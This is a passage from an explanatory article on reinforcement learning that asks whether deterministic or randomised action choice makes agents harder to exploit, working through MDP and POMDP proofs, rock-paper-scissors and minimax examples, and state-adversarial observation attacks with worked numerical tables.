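# Value-based and policy-based reinforcement learning: does a fixed or a random choice of action make an agent easier to attack?

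## How value-based and policy-based agents choose their actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its methods fall into two broad families. A value-based method estimates how much reward each action is likely to bring in the long run, and the agent then normally takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-based method adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, usually by learning a probability for each action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A typical policy-based agent may therefore respond differently to the same input on different occasions, while a typical value-based agent takes the same action each time.

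An opponent who can predict an agent's next move can prepare for it, and someone who tampers with the agent's inputs may need only a small change to make it choose a different action. Randomness in the agent's choices might make both kinds of attack less effective, but it might also make the agent worse at its job. Whether it helps depends on the attack and on how the agent chooses actions, which is separate from what it learns. The terms "value-based" and "policy-based" make the two easy to confuse.

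### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes as a loop. At each time step the agent receives the state s of its environment and selects an action a. One step later it receives a numerical reward r and a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

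One example in the book is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the best action for the next minute may not be the best for the whole day.

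For this reason the agent maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual definitions, in which a policy is deterministic if it puts all its probability on a single action and stochastic otherwise. A stochastic policy can therefore be nearly deterministic, with almost all its probability on one action.

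### Learning values

The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s first and follows the policy afterwards. Both values depend on the policy. Sutton and Barto describe a small grid world in which every move out of one special square earns 10 points. Under a policy of random moves, with γ = 0.9, that square has a value of only 8.8, because the move takes the agent near the edge of the grid, where an agent moving at random often bumps into the wall and loses points.

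Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the action values of the best possible policy from experience. After each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state and α is a small step size. Suppose that the current estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 1.0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.54. Over many visits, rewards that come late in an episode work their way back to the actions that led to them.

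Once the agent has its estimates, the greedy rule turns them into behaviour:

a = argmax Q(s, a)

Greedy selection takes the action with the highest Q-value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that this recovers the optimal policy if the values are those of that policy. When the values are approximate, the greedy choice depends only on their order, so the right action can still rank first despite large errors, and a small error can be enough to put the wrong one first.

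A learner that always followed the greedy rule would never test whether the other actions had become better than its estimates. The common remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the highest-valued action, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. Another remedy is the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). Raising the temperature T makes the probabilities more equal, while lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-valued action.

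Q-learning allows the agent to explore by one rule and learn about another. The maximum in its update assumes that the agent will act greedily from then on, whatever it actually does next. In the tabular case, the estimates still converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions. Sutton and Barto illustrate the consequence with a walk along a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and the agent explores with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the agent sometimes falls off because of its random steps. Sarsa, a related method that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If ε shrinks gradually, both methods end up on the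 shortest path. In this example, the harm comes from the random action rule and not from the values Q-learning has learned, which are better than Sarsa's for an agent that always acts greedily.

### Learning the policy itself

A policy-based method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy, typically the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return J(θ). For discrete actions, the network usually computes a preference for each action, and a softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, it can compute the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.

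The difficulty is to find out which change of θ helps. A change alters what the agent does in each state, and it also alters which states the agent gets into, and that second effect depends on an environment the agent usually does not know. The policy gradient theorem gets round this. It states that

∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s, θ)

where ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, μ(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, and ∝ means "proportional to". No derivative of μ appears, so the learner need not know how its own changes shift the states it will meet. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a | s, θ) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions that the agent really draws. The observed return G can then stand in for Q(s, a), because Q(s, a) is its average, and the formula becomes

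∇J(θ) ∝ E[ G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ) ]

with E for the average over the agent's experience. The simplest algorithm of the family, REINFORCE, takes a small step along the bracketed quantity for each action in an episode. In words: make the action you took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. The logarithm brings in a division by the action's probability, without which frequent actions would gain ground merely by coming up often.

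Policy-gradient methods need action probabilities because these change smoothly with θ, which gives the method a gradient to follow. Under a greedy rule, a tiny change in θ usually leaves the chosen action the same, but at some point it switches the choice abruptly. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025, a repost of a much older paper) uses stochastic policies because the performance of a greedy policy is in general not differentiable in the parameters. Sutton and Barto attribute the stronger convergence guarantees of policy-gradient methods largely to the same smoothness. The agent also needs randomness to try different actions and keep learning. With a softmax over preferences, the update to the preference of the action taken is proportional to 1 − π(a | s, θ), so an action with probability one gets no update and learning in that state stops.

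A policy that is stochastic at the start of training may be nearly deterministic by the end. Softmax probabilities over action values settle at specific levels because the values converge to numbers a finite distance apart. Preferences don't have to converge to particular values. If the best policy is deterministic, as some optimal policy always is in an ordinary MDP, training keeps raising the preference for the best action relative to the rest. A policy that started out nearly uniform may end up taking one action 99 times in 100. Such an agent is still stochastic by definition, but its randomness might make little difference to an attacker.

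Returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, so REINFORCE learns slowly. Subtracting an estimate of V(s) from G leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce the noise considerably. Actor-critic methods replace the full return with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. Most policy-based algorithms in current use learn values, but they are still policy-based because the agent does not consult those values when it acts. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a paper on a financial application, summarises the textbook division as one between methods that derive a policy from a value function and methods that learn a policy "with no value function at all". The second description fits plain REINFORCE but not the policy-based algorithms that also learn values.

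### The algorithms by name

Most of the experiments on this subject use one or more of seven algorithms, five of which are described here. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table, trained on stored past experience. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of an actor-critic agent in parallel, and all of them update one shared network. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far a single update may move the action probabilities. PPO (proximal policy optimization) restrains updates in a similar way with less computation, by removing the incentive to change a probability once it has moved by a set ratio. SAC (soft actor-critic) rewards the agent both for doing its task and for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The second reward is called an entropy bonus.

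DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is unusual because its policy network outputs a single action with no probabilities attached. It does not need probabilities because it is designed for continuous actions, so a small change in θ shifts the action slightly instead of switching it to a different one, and a learned Q-function gives the direction of the shift. During training, the agent adds noise to its actions to explore. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) keeps this design but trains two Q-networks, uses the lower of their estimates, and updates the policy less often. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follows the usual custom of covering DQN and its improvements in one part of the book and policy gradients, actor-critic learning, PPO and SAC in another. This custom groups algorithms by what they learn, and DDPG shows that the grouping does not determine whether a trained agent acts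 randomly.

### Two separate choices

The action rule turns the network's output into an action, either by taking the top-ranked action or by sampling one. Value-based and policy-based agents can each use either rule, and all four combinations occur in practice.

| | Takes one fixed action | Draws an action |
|---|---|---|
| Learns action values | DQN with the greedy rule | Q-values with softmax or epsilon-greedy sampling |
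| Learns the policy itself | DDPG, TD3, or PPO run at its most likely action | PPO or A3C, sampled from the learned probabilities |

An agent can switch between deterministic and random action choice after training without any change to its weights. PPO, a policy-based method, gives a deterministic agent if it is trained with sampling and then deployed to always take its most likely action. DQN, a value-based method, can be run with some random actions, and often has been, though usually with few. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, the test runs used ε = 0.05, so about one step in twenty was random. The paper contrasted this with HNeat, an evolutionary method whose deterministic policies got the same score every time. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists Atari settings of ε = 0.01 in training and 0.001 in evaluation.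 In *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023), a variant of DQN learned Pong while ε fell from 1 to 0.01, then played its test games with ε = 0.

Epsilon-greedy randomness is meant for exploration, so experimenters reduce or remove it after training. None of these papers uses it as a defence. Comparing DQN with A3C under attack therefore changes at least two things at once. If A3C resists attack better, the cause may be how it learned or that it samples its actions, and the only way to tell is to keep the trained network and change the action rule.

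### One decision in numbers

The table gives the probability of each action under four rules, for a state with three actions and estimated Q = (1.0, 0.9, 0.2). It also gives the average Q that the agent obtains under each rule if the estimates are right.

| Action rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.970 |
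| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.425 | 0.384 | 0.191 | 0.809 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0002 | 0.973 |

In this example, which actions an agent randomizes over matters more than how random it is. The greedy rule always takes action 1. Softmax at temperature 1 is hard to predict but loses reward, mainly because it takes the poor third action almost one time in five. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 removes nearly all of that loss, and the agent still switches between the two good actions. Epsilon-greedy loses about as much reward as softmax at temperature 0.1 but is much easier to predict, because half of the times it doesn't take action 1, it takes the third action, which earns almost nothing.

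Now suppose a small disturbance changes the estimates to (0.94, 0.96, 0.2) while the true values stay the same. The greedy agent switches completely from action 1 to action 2. Under softmax at temperature 1, the probability of action 1 falls only from 0.425 to 0.400, so the softmax agent changes its behaviour less. Yet the greedy agent still earns 0.9 after the disturbance, while the softmax agent earns about 0.81 with or without it. At temperature 0.1, the disturbed softmax agent earns about 0.94, more than either. One invented state proves nothing about agents in general, but this example shows that how much an attack changes an agent's actions is a separate question from how well the agent performs under attack.

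### Three threats

One threat that researchers study is the observation attack, in which an attacker makes a small change to the agent's input, such as a few pixels of a game screen, without changing the true state. The agent then chooses an action suited to a situation it is not in. How much the attacker can do depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the agent's network and can compute its output for any input, but does not know the outcome of its random draws. The attacker can therefore predict the next action of the greedy agent in the example with certainty. If the agent instead uses softmax at temperature 1, the attacker's best guess is right 42.5% of the time.

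An opponent can learn to beat an agent without altering its inputs. The opponent follows the rules of a shared game and searches for a strategy that beats the agent, which has stopped learning. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than an opponent could earn against an optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always shows rock loses every round to an opponent who always shows paper. Nobody can average more than 0 against an optimal player, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1 point per round.

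The environment can also change between training and use without an attack. The rewards may differ from those in training, or the dynamics p(s′, r | s, a) may change, as when a robot's floor becomes slippery. The action that takes effect may also differ slightly from the one the agent chose. In these cases the agent's observations are accurate and nobody need be studying its behavior, so being hard to predict doesn't help in itself. If a stochastic policy does better, it must be for another reason.

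## Proofs about hidden information and opponents

If an agent can see everything that matters and nobody is adapting to it, it has no need to act at random. The proof is short, but its assumptions fail when the agent's view is incomplete or when it faces an opponent. In those cases, a stochastic policy can do better than any deterministic one.

### Why an ordinary MDP needs no randomness

Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the highest it can get after taking action a there. A policy that draws its first action with probabilities π(a | s) can expect at most

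Σₐ π(a | s) Q\*(s, a) ≤ max Q\*(s, a)

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. An agent therefore loses nothing if it takes the top action now and behaves as well as possible afterwards. The same holds in the next state, and in the one after that. Once the agent has taken the top action for n steps, the discount factor shrinks everything still to come by γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So an agent that takes the top action in every state gets V\* from every state, and its policy is deterministic.

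Remembering the past would not help such an agent either. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, proves this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. For any starting state and any policy, even one that uses its whole history, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and makes the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. The return is the sum of those visits multiplied by their rewards, so both policies have the same return.

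The theorem does not rule out stochastic policies that are equally good. If two actions tie for the highest value, the agent can be unpredictable by choosing between them at random, without lowering its expected return. In states with only one best action, randomizing does lower it. As RL Theory points out, ties are easy to produce, since adding a copy of an existing action creates one in every state where that action is best.

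The proof needs three assumptions besides finiteness and discounting.

- The agent observes the full state.
- The environment is fixed, so the probabilities of rewards and next states do not depend on what anyone has learned about the agent.
- The goal is the expected return.

He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a task with a fixed number of steps still has an optimal deterministic policy, but the policy has to depend on the time step. For example, a can-collecting robot with one minute left has little reason to go and recharge.

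An entropy bonus breaks the third assumption. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that with this bonus the solution is always stochastic and gives every action some probability, because the agent maximises something other than expected return. They add that many papers train agents this way and then evaluate the deterministic version.

Aversion to risk can also make a random decision strictly better than every deterministic one. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann show this for some goals of decision makers who care about the spread of outcomes, or who do not know the true probabilities and prepare for the worst ones. Suppose you have to put a single guard at one of two doors and want to limit the worst case. If you always guard the same door, the worst case is certain failure, because the intruder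 may use the other one. Tossing a coin reduces that to failure half the time, as long as the intruder chooses a door without seeing the result.

### When different states look alike

Real agents often have incomplete observations. A camera doesn't show what is behind a wall, and a card player can't see the other players' hands. In the mathematical model for this, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that several states may share. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone.

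Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a small example to show what this does to the theorem. The agent has two actions, A and B, and can be in either of two states that look identical to it. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

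A deterministic memoryless policy must always choose A or always choose B. At best it earns R once, moves, and then loses R at every later step, for a return of R − γR/(1 − γ). A coin toss between A and B earns 0 on average at every step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the fixed choice returns −8, the coin toss returns 0 on average, and an agent that could see the state would get 10. Both gaps grow with R, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the best stochastic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than the best policy that sees the state.

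Sutton and Barto give a less artificial example, a corridor of three squares with a goal at the right end. The agent starts in the leftmost square, and every step costs 1 point. In the first and third squares, "left" and "right" work normally, except that "left" in the first square has no effect. In the middle square the two are swapped. All three squares look the same to the agent. If it always chooses right, it moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. If it always chooses left, it never leaves the first square.

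Now let the agent choose right with probability p. There is no discounting, so the expected returns from the three squares satisfy

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

and solving them for the starting square gives

v₁ = (2p − 4) / (p(1 − p))

| How the agent chooses | Probability of right | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, prefers left, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | −82.1 |
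| Fair coin | 0.50 | −12.0 |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.586 | −11.66 |
| Epsilon-greedy, prefers right, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | −44.2 |
| Agent that can tell the squares apart | not applicable | −3 |

The maximum is at p = 2 − √2, which matches Sutton and Barto's figures apart from rounding. The two epsilon-greedy agents reach the goal only because they occasionally step at random, so with ε = 0 neither would reach it. Choosing either action with equal probability does nearly as well as the best policy, so the exact probability matters little in this corridor.

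Sutton and Barto use the corridor to argue for policy-based methods. A value-based agent has one estimate for "right" and one for "left", and under the greedy rule it picks the action with the higher estimate. Softmax would give some intermediate probability, but the two estimates don't show that it should be 0.59. REINFORCE adjusts the probability directly, and in their experiment it gets close to the best return if the step size is well chosen.

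*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has another three-state example, in which the agent observes nothing. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and the other always gives −0.5. The best policy that never changes over time takes the second action with a probability of about 0.39.

Randomness helps only where the agent is unsure of its state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that for any memoryless policy there is another, at least as good, that acts deterministically whenever the observation identifies the state. For example, an agent that cannot tell two corridors apart still has no reason to act randomly in a room it recognises.

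### What memory changes

An agent with a memory often doesn't need randomness. In the corridor, it can count its steps, go right, left and right again, and finish with −3. In the two-state example, it can alternate between A and B. At worst it starts on the wrong action, loses R once and then earns R on every later step, which comes to 8 with the numbers above.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives the general result that if an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, its best deterministic policy performs as well as any random one. The full record of observations and actions can serve as a state, which the agent observes completely, so the averaging argument applies to each possible record. Such an agent may respond differently to the same observation when its record is different, but someone who knows the record and the policy can still predict its actions perfectly.

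A full record grows without limit, so real agents keep a summary or the last few observations. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a 2008 result of Yu and Bertsekas showing that deterministic policies with a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. It also cites experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on the general claim that stochastic memoryless policies do better. The constructed examples prove that their advantage can be large, but how often it is large in practice seems to depend on what the observations leave out.

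Sometimes the goal is hidden. Eysenbach and Levine imagine a cookie in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar never finds a cookie in the right one. Suppose instead that the agent opens jar i with probability πᵢ and forgets each attempt before the next. If the cookie is in jar i, the agent needs 1/πᵢ attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine show that the expected number of attempts is lowest when each πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that the cookie is in jar i. If that probability is 0.8 for the left jar and 0.2 for the right, the agent should open the left jar two-thirds of the time, and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent with a memory can open the left jar first and then, if necessary, the right, which takes 1.2 attempts on average.

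None of these examples has an adversary. Randomness helps in them because it lets a forgetful agent escape situations where it would otherwise keep making the same mistake.

### When the opponent adapts

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman dropped the assumption of a fixed environment. A Markov game is an MDP with more than one agent, in which rewards and next states depend on all the agents' actions. Littman considered two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. How well a policy does in such a game depends on the opponent, and Littman judged each policy by its performance against its worst-case opponent.

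Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it scores r − s per round on average. Always playing scissors scores p − r, and always playing rock scores s − p.

The opponent doesn't need to consider random strategies. The agent has stopped learning, so the opponent can treat it as part of a fixed environment, and by the theorem about MDPs, the opponent has a deterministic best response. The largest of the three numbers is therefore the most any opponent can earn. It is also the policy's exploitability, because an optimal player would concede 0.

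| Agent's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent's rock earns | Opponent's paper earns | Opponent's scissors earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy rock, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Epsilon-greedy play gives very little protection. A best response here earns 1 − ε per round, so the ε = 0.05 that DQN used in its Atari test runs would reduce the loss only from 1 to 0.95. A coin toss between rock and paper is far harder to predict, but it still loses half a point per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, which beats rock and ties with paper.

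A random policy protects an agent only if its probabilities are right for the game, so more randomness is not always safer. If rock's win over scissors counts 2 points and the other wins still count 1, an opponent who always shows rock against equal thirds wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, a profit of 1/3 per round. The safe policy in this game plays rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, and all three replies earn exactly 0 against it. In the ordinary game, that same policy would lose 0.25 per round to an opponent who always shows scissors.

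### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that safe probabilities exist in every finite game between two players with opposite interests. Let M(a, o) be the agent's reward when it plays a and the opponent plays o. Let π be the agent's probabilities and σ the opponent's. The minimax theorem states that

max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) M(a, o) = min over σ of max over a of Σₒ σ(o) M(a, o)

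The left side is what the agent can secure if it has to announce its probabilities first and the opponent then picks the best reply. The right side is what the agent can secure if the opponent has to announce first. Both sides equal the value of the game. If the players could use only fixed actions, the two sides would usually differ. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who had to announce an action first would lose every round, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. With random play, both sides are 0.

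Littman finds the agent's probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program finds the largest v for which the agent's expected reward is at least v against each of the opponent's actions. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it returns v = 0 and a probability of 1/3 for each action. This also follows directly from the opponent's three possible expected earnings, r − s, p − r and s − p, where r, p and s are the agent's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. These earnings add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only if r = p = s.

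The result also holds in games with many states. Every Markov game of this type has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but that policy may have to be stochastic. Littman illustrates this with a soccer game on a four-by-five grid, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. A player with the ball loses it by trying to enter the square where the other player is standing. In one position, the defender can indefinitely block any fixed choice that it knows the attacker will make. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between moving south and standing still.

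The minimax policy can earn less than other policies against a weak opponent, because it limits what a best response can gain and is not designed to exploit mistakes. Against someone who always shows rock, choosing each move with probability one third earns an average of 0 per round, while always showing paper earns 1. The minimax guarantee applies only to games with two players and opposite interests. In other games, an equilibrium still exists if players may randomise, as Eysenbach and Levine note, citing Nash's theorem, but a player who follows its part of the equilibrium may do badly if the others do not follow theirs.

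### The opponent must commit before the draw

All of this assumes that the opponent chooses its action without seeing which action the agent has drawn. Matching pennies shows why this timing matters. The agent and the opponent each show heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 point if the coins match, and the agent wins 1 point if they differ.

| Agent's policy | Opponent knows the probabilities but not the draw | Opponent sees the draw first |
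|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Opponent earns 1 | Opponent earns 1 |
| Heads with probability 0.7 | Opponent earns 0.4 | Opponent earns 1 |
| Fair coin | Opponent earns 0 | Opponent earns 1 |

An opponent who sees the coin simply copies it, and the agent's probabilities make no difference. For any game of this kind, the agent's expected reward against such an opponent is

Σₐ π(a) min over o of M(a, o) ≤ max over a of min over o of M(a, o)

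An agent gains nothing by choosing at random against an opponent who moves second and sees everything. As in an ordinary MDP, the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the individual actions. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some fixed action does at least as well.

Backgammon and tic-tac-toe have good deterministic policies because the players take turns and nothing is secret. Littman attributes the need for randomness to the agent's uncertainty about the opponent's current move and to its need to avoid being "second guessed". Even when players take turns, they may need randomness if something stays hidden. A poker player sees the other's bet before replying but doesn't see the cards, so sometimes betting on a weak hand can keep a player's bets from revealing the hand.

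Researchers reached a similar conclusion about online algorithms, which must answer each request before they know the next. They measure how many times worse such an algorithm does than the best solution in hindsight. The strongest adversary they usually consider chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen recall that if a randomised algorithm can guarantee a certain ratio against this adversary, a deterministic one can guarantee the same ratio. They also prove that this need not hold in a distributed setting, where separate processors share the work.

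Randomness can still help against a white-box attacker, who cannot predict the random draws. It stops helping if the attacker can also read the random number generator, or can see the action and respond before it takes effect. The same distinction applies to the proofs about falsified observations.

### Optimal policies and learned policies

These proofs establish which kinds of policy can be optimal, but a given algorithm may learn a much worse one. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, suppose Q-learning explores by choosing A and B equally often. Each action then yields a reward of R as often as −R, so both value estimates settle at 0, and a greedy agent that always breaks the tie the same way ends up with one of the two bad fixed policies. Singh and colleagues also prove that under hidden state, unlike in an ordinary MDP, the values Q-learning reaches depend on how the agent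 explored. They conjecture that in general Q-learning will not find even the best deterministic memoryless policy.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) proposed a practical algorithm that searches among stochastic policies. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE also search among stochastic policies, but in general they are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum.

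In games, ordinary action values lack the information that the agent needs. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock's win counts double, all three of the agent's actions have a value of exactly 0 when the opponent plays the safe policy (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The greedy rule picks one of them and becomes fully predictable. Softmax gives each action a probability of 1/3 at any temperature, which loses 1/3 per round on average to an opponent who switches to rock. Littman's minimax-Q, a value-based method, avoids this problem by learning a value for each pair of agent and opponent actions and computing the agent's probabilities from those values.

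A policy-based method can represent the right probabilities, but training may not find them. If PPO trains against an opponent whose strategy never changes and who plays rock slightly too often, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose best policy is to play paper every time. Training pushes the agent towards that policy, which is as exploitable as always playing rock.

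## Proofs about falsified observations

In an observation attack, the agent cannot see its true state, and an attacker who knows its policy chooses what it sees instead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem and gives a case where choosing an action by coin toss guarantees a better result than any deterministic policy without memory. Later work found conditions under which a deterministic policy can give as good a guarantee as a random one.

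### The state-adversarial MDP

A state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) added for every state s. When the true state is s, an adversary may show the agent any state in B(s). For a car that locates itself by satellite, B(s) might contain every position within five metres of the true one. The agent sees a state ŝ and draws its action from π(a | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

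The adversary picks the observation that does the most harm to the agent's particular policy, whereas in a POMDP the probability of each observation is fixed in advance. Unlike the opponent in a Markov game, the adversary can influence the true state only by misleading the agent.

The value of a fixed policy against the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

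where the second sum runs over all next states and rewards. The policy responds to ŝ and the environment responds to s. Because the minimum stands outside the average over actions, the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but has to choose ŝ before the draw. To solve the equation, you can start with V = 0 everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every state, put the results back in and repeat. Zhang and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ.

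They also show that the adversary, like any opponent of a fixed policy, faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the states it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A single deterministic attack is therefore the worst for the agent from every starting state. An attacker can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The agent's problem is harder because it has to choose a policy before the adversary responds.

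### An example with three states

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses an example with three states and two actions. One action stays in the current state, and the other moves to the next, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 point when it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 point at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

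Without an attack, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two, which returns 100 from every start. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so the agent moves and earns nothing. The return falls from 100 to 0 because the adversary can cause a wrong action every time. A single wrong action would lower the return by only 1 point, because the agent could earn a point at every later step.

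There are eight deterministic memoryless policies, one for each way of assigning "stay" or "move" to the three observations. Six of them choose different actions for different observations, and the adversary can reduce the score of each to 0 by showing an observation that makes the agent stay when it is in state 1 and one that makes it move when it is elsewhere. The other two, "always stay" and "always move", don't depend on the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them. A policy that chooses by a fair coin flip doesn't depend on the observation either, and it earns half a point per step on average in every state.

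The table gives the return of each policy under the worst attack. The last row and the column of averages are not in the paper but follow from the same rules.

| Policy | Start in 1 | Start in 2 | Start in 3 | Average over starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
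| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

Zhang and colleagues draw two theorems from this example. One is that a state-adversarial MDP can have a stochastic policy that no deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as from every starting state. Here that policy is the fair coin. "Always stay" does better than the coin from states 2 and 3 but worse from state 1, and "always move" does worse from all three.

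Their other theorem is that there may be no optimal memoryless policy, even if the agent can randomise. An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To match "always stay" from states 2 and 3, it would have to earn a point at every step there. To score more than 0 from state 1, it would have to move at least sometimes when it sees one of the three states. But the adversary can show it that state when it is really in state 2 or 3, so it would sometimes move there and lose points. Littman's Markov games don't have this problem because the players see the true state and can choose suitable probabilities for each one, whereas the adversary in the three-state example can force the agent to use the same probabilities in all three states.

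A best policy does exist once you decide which starts matter. If you care about the worst start, staying with probability 0.9 guarantees 60.7, well above the fair coin's 50 and almost the highest figure that any memoryless policy can reach. If the agent is equally likely to start in each state, "always stay" has the highest average. To see why, suppose the adversary shows the same state all the time. The agent then stays with some fixed probability q. Since it leaves every state equally often, it remains equally likely to be in any of the three, and its average reward per step is

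(1 − q)/3 + q/3 + q/3 = (1 + q)/3

This is largest at q = 1, so no memoryless policy can average more than 66.7 against the worst adversary. The deterministic policy "always stay" reaches that average. Whether acting randomly helps in this example therefore depends on the guarantee you want.

### Memory under attack

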